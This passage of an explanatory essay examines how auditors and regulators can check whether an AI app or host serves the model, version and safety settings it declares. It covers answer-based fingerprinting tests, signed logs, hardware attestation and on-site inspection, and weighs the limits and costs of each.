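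Catching a host that always substitutes another model now takes little effort. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, used five simple questions that ask a model to choose from a list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, such as the preference for A in the example above. The researchers asked each question 50 times and compared the answers with stored ones from a trusted source. They tested all 240 possible substitutions among 16 current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

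For the four models studied most closely, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents and gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. That accuracy is a little flattering because 15 of every 16 hosts in the experiment were dishonest, so wrongly flagging 5% of the honest hosts would lower it by only 0.3 percentage points.

### Testing the owl

These researchers mostly tested endpoints, where they could send any question and choose many of the settings. A finished consumer app is much harder to test.

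**The system prompt can change the answers.** When Miao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol a persona, every audit raised an alarm, although the model was the same. Fernleaf's owl would probably cause false alarms too, and so can other settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that flagged a different model 78% of the time, but also flagged the same model 61% of the time after a change in how much it reasoned before answering.

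**Filters can block an auditor's questions.** If the auditor asks the owl to pick a colour 50 times, it may reply that it only helps with homework.

**An auditor can't rely on the original model as a reference copy if the product uses a fine-tuned version.** If Fernleaf has trained Marram's model on marked homework, the trained model's answers should differ from the original's. The auditor then needs a copy of Fernleaf Tutor, which only Fernleaf can supply. If Marram's model is closed, the auditor also loses access to the original once Marram retires the snapshot.

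The app may limit the number of questions a user can ask each day. At 20 a day, an audit of 250 questions would take nearly two weeks, and the model could change in that time.

An auditor can sometimes get around these problems by reading an app's settings page or network traffic, which is how a developer found Kimi's name in Cursor. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used both sources, along with users' discussions, to identify the models behind a set of applications, but some makers had renamed their models or left the names out.

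A determined provider can defeat any test that relies on the product's answers, so a pass is only weak evidence that the declaration is true. A failure is still a reason to investigate.

A confidential declaration would improve the test. If Fernleaf gave a regulator its exact snapshot, system prompt and filter settings, the regulator could build a copy of the owl and compare its answers to ordinary homework questions with the app's. A close match would support all three parts of the declaration. A mismatch wouldn't show which part was wrong, but the regulator could ask Fernleaf to explain it.

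### Logs, chips and inspectors

Three other methods don't rely on judging a model by its answers, but each needs the company's cooperation.

**Signed logs.** Northpier could sign a record of every answer, giving the time, the model, the snapshot and a hash of the system prompt. It could link the records so that later edits would be obvious. But a signature proves that Northpier made the record, not that the record is true. *Notarized Agents* (2026), which proposes a similar log for AI agents, warns that such a log can't reveal entries its operator withholds or never makes.

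**Hardware attestation.** Northpier could run the model in a protected part of a processor that even the operating system can't read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the chip hashes the code and data there and signs the result with a key traceable to the manufacturer. An auditor then compares the hash with the expected one. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also ties each answer to the model's parameters and the system prompt.

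The slowdown seems manageable. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way on one Nvidia chip, it produced about 3% less text per second with 64 simultaneous requests, and 15% less with a single request.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that attestation covers the model's version only if the operator includes the model file in what the chip measures, which not all operators do. Attestation also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. Marram would have to publish the expected hash, and Fernleaf's own server would need attestation too, since it could send some questions to a different host. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that attestation proves which code is running but doesn't prove that the code is harmless.

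**Inspection.** An auditor with access to Fernleaf's systems could read the system prompt and filter thresholds, trace a test question to Northpier, and compare Northpier's invoices with the declaration. The auditor could also check the training records behind Fernleaf Tutor. Inspection is the most complete method but the most expensive, and it shows only what the companies were running during the visit. Northpier would have to admit the auditor as well, because Fernleaf can't show what happens on Northpier's servers.

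The table shows what each method can check:

| Method | Model | Version | Safety configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Usually, with a good reference copy | Sometimes | Only indirectly, by rebuilding the product |
| Signed logs | What the host recorded | What the host recorded, with dates | Only settings in the log |
| Hardware attestation | Yes, if the chip measures the model file | Yes, on the same condition | Only prompts and filters that the chip measures |
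| Inspection | Yes, on the day | Yes, on the day | Yes, on the day |

The methods can also be combined. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how an auditor with detailed logs of the software and data could use a chip's signatures to check that they ran as claimed. An inspector could then check what happened before the visit.

A regulator couldn't afford to inspect 1,000 apps. It could test them all by comparing answers, ask for logs from those that failed twice (about 20 in the earlier example), and inspect the ones whose logs didn't explain the failure. It should also inspect a few randomly chosen apps that passed, because an app whose provider had learned to defeat the test would pass too.
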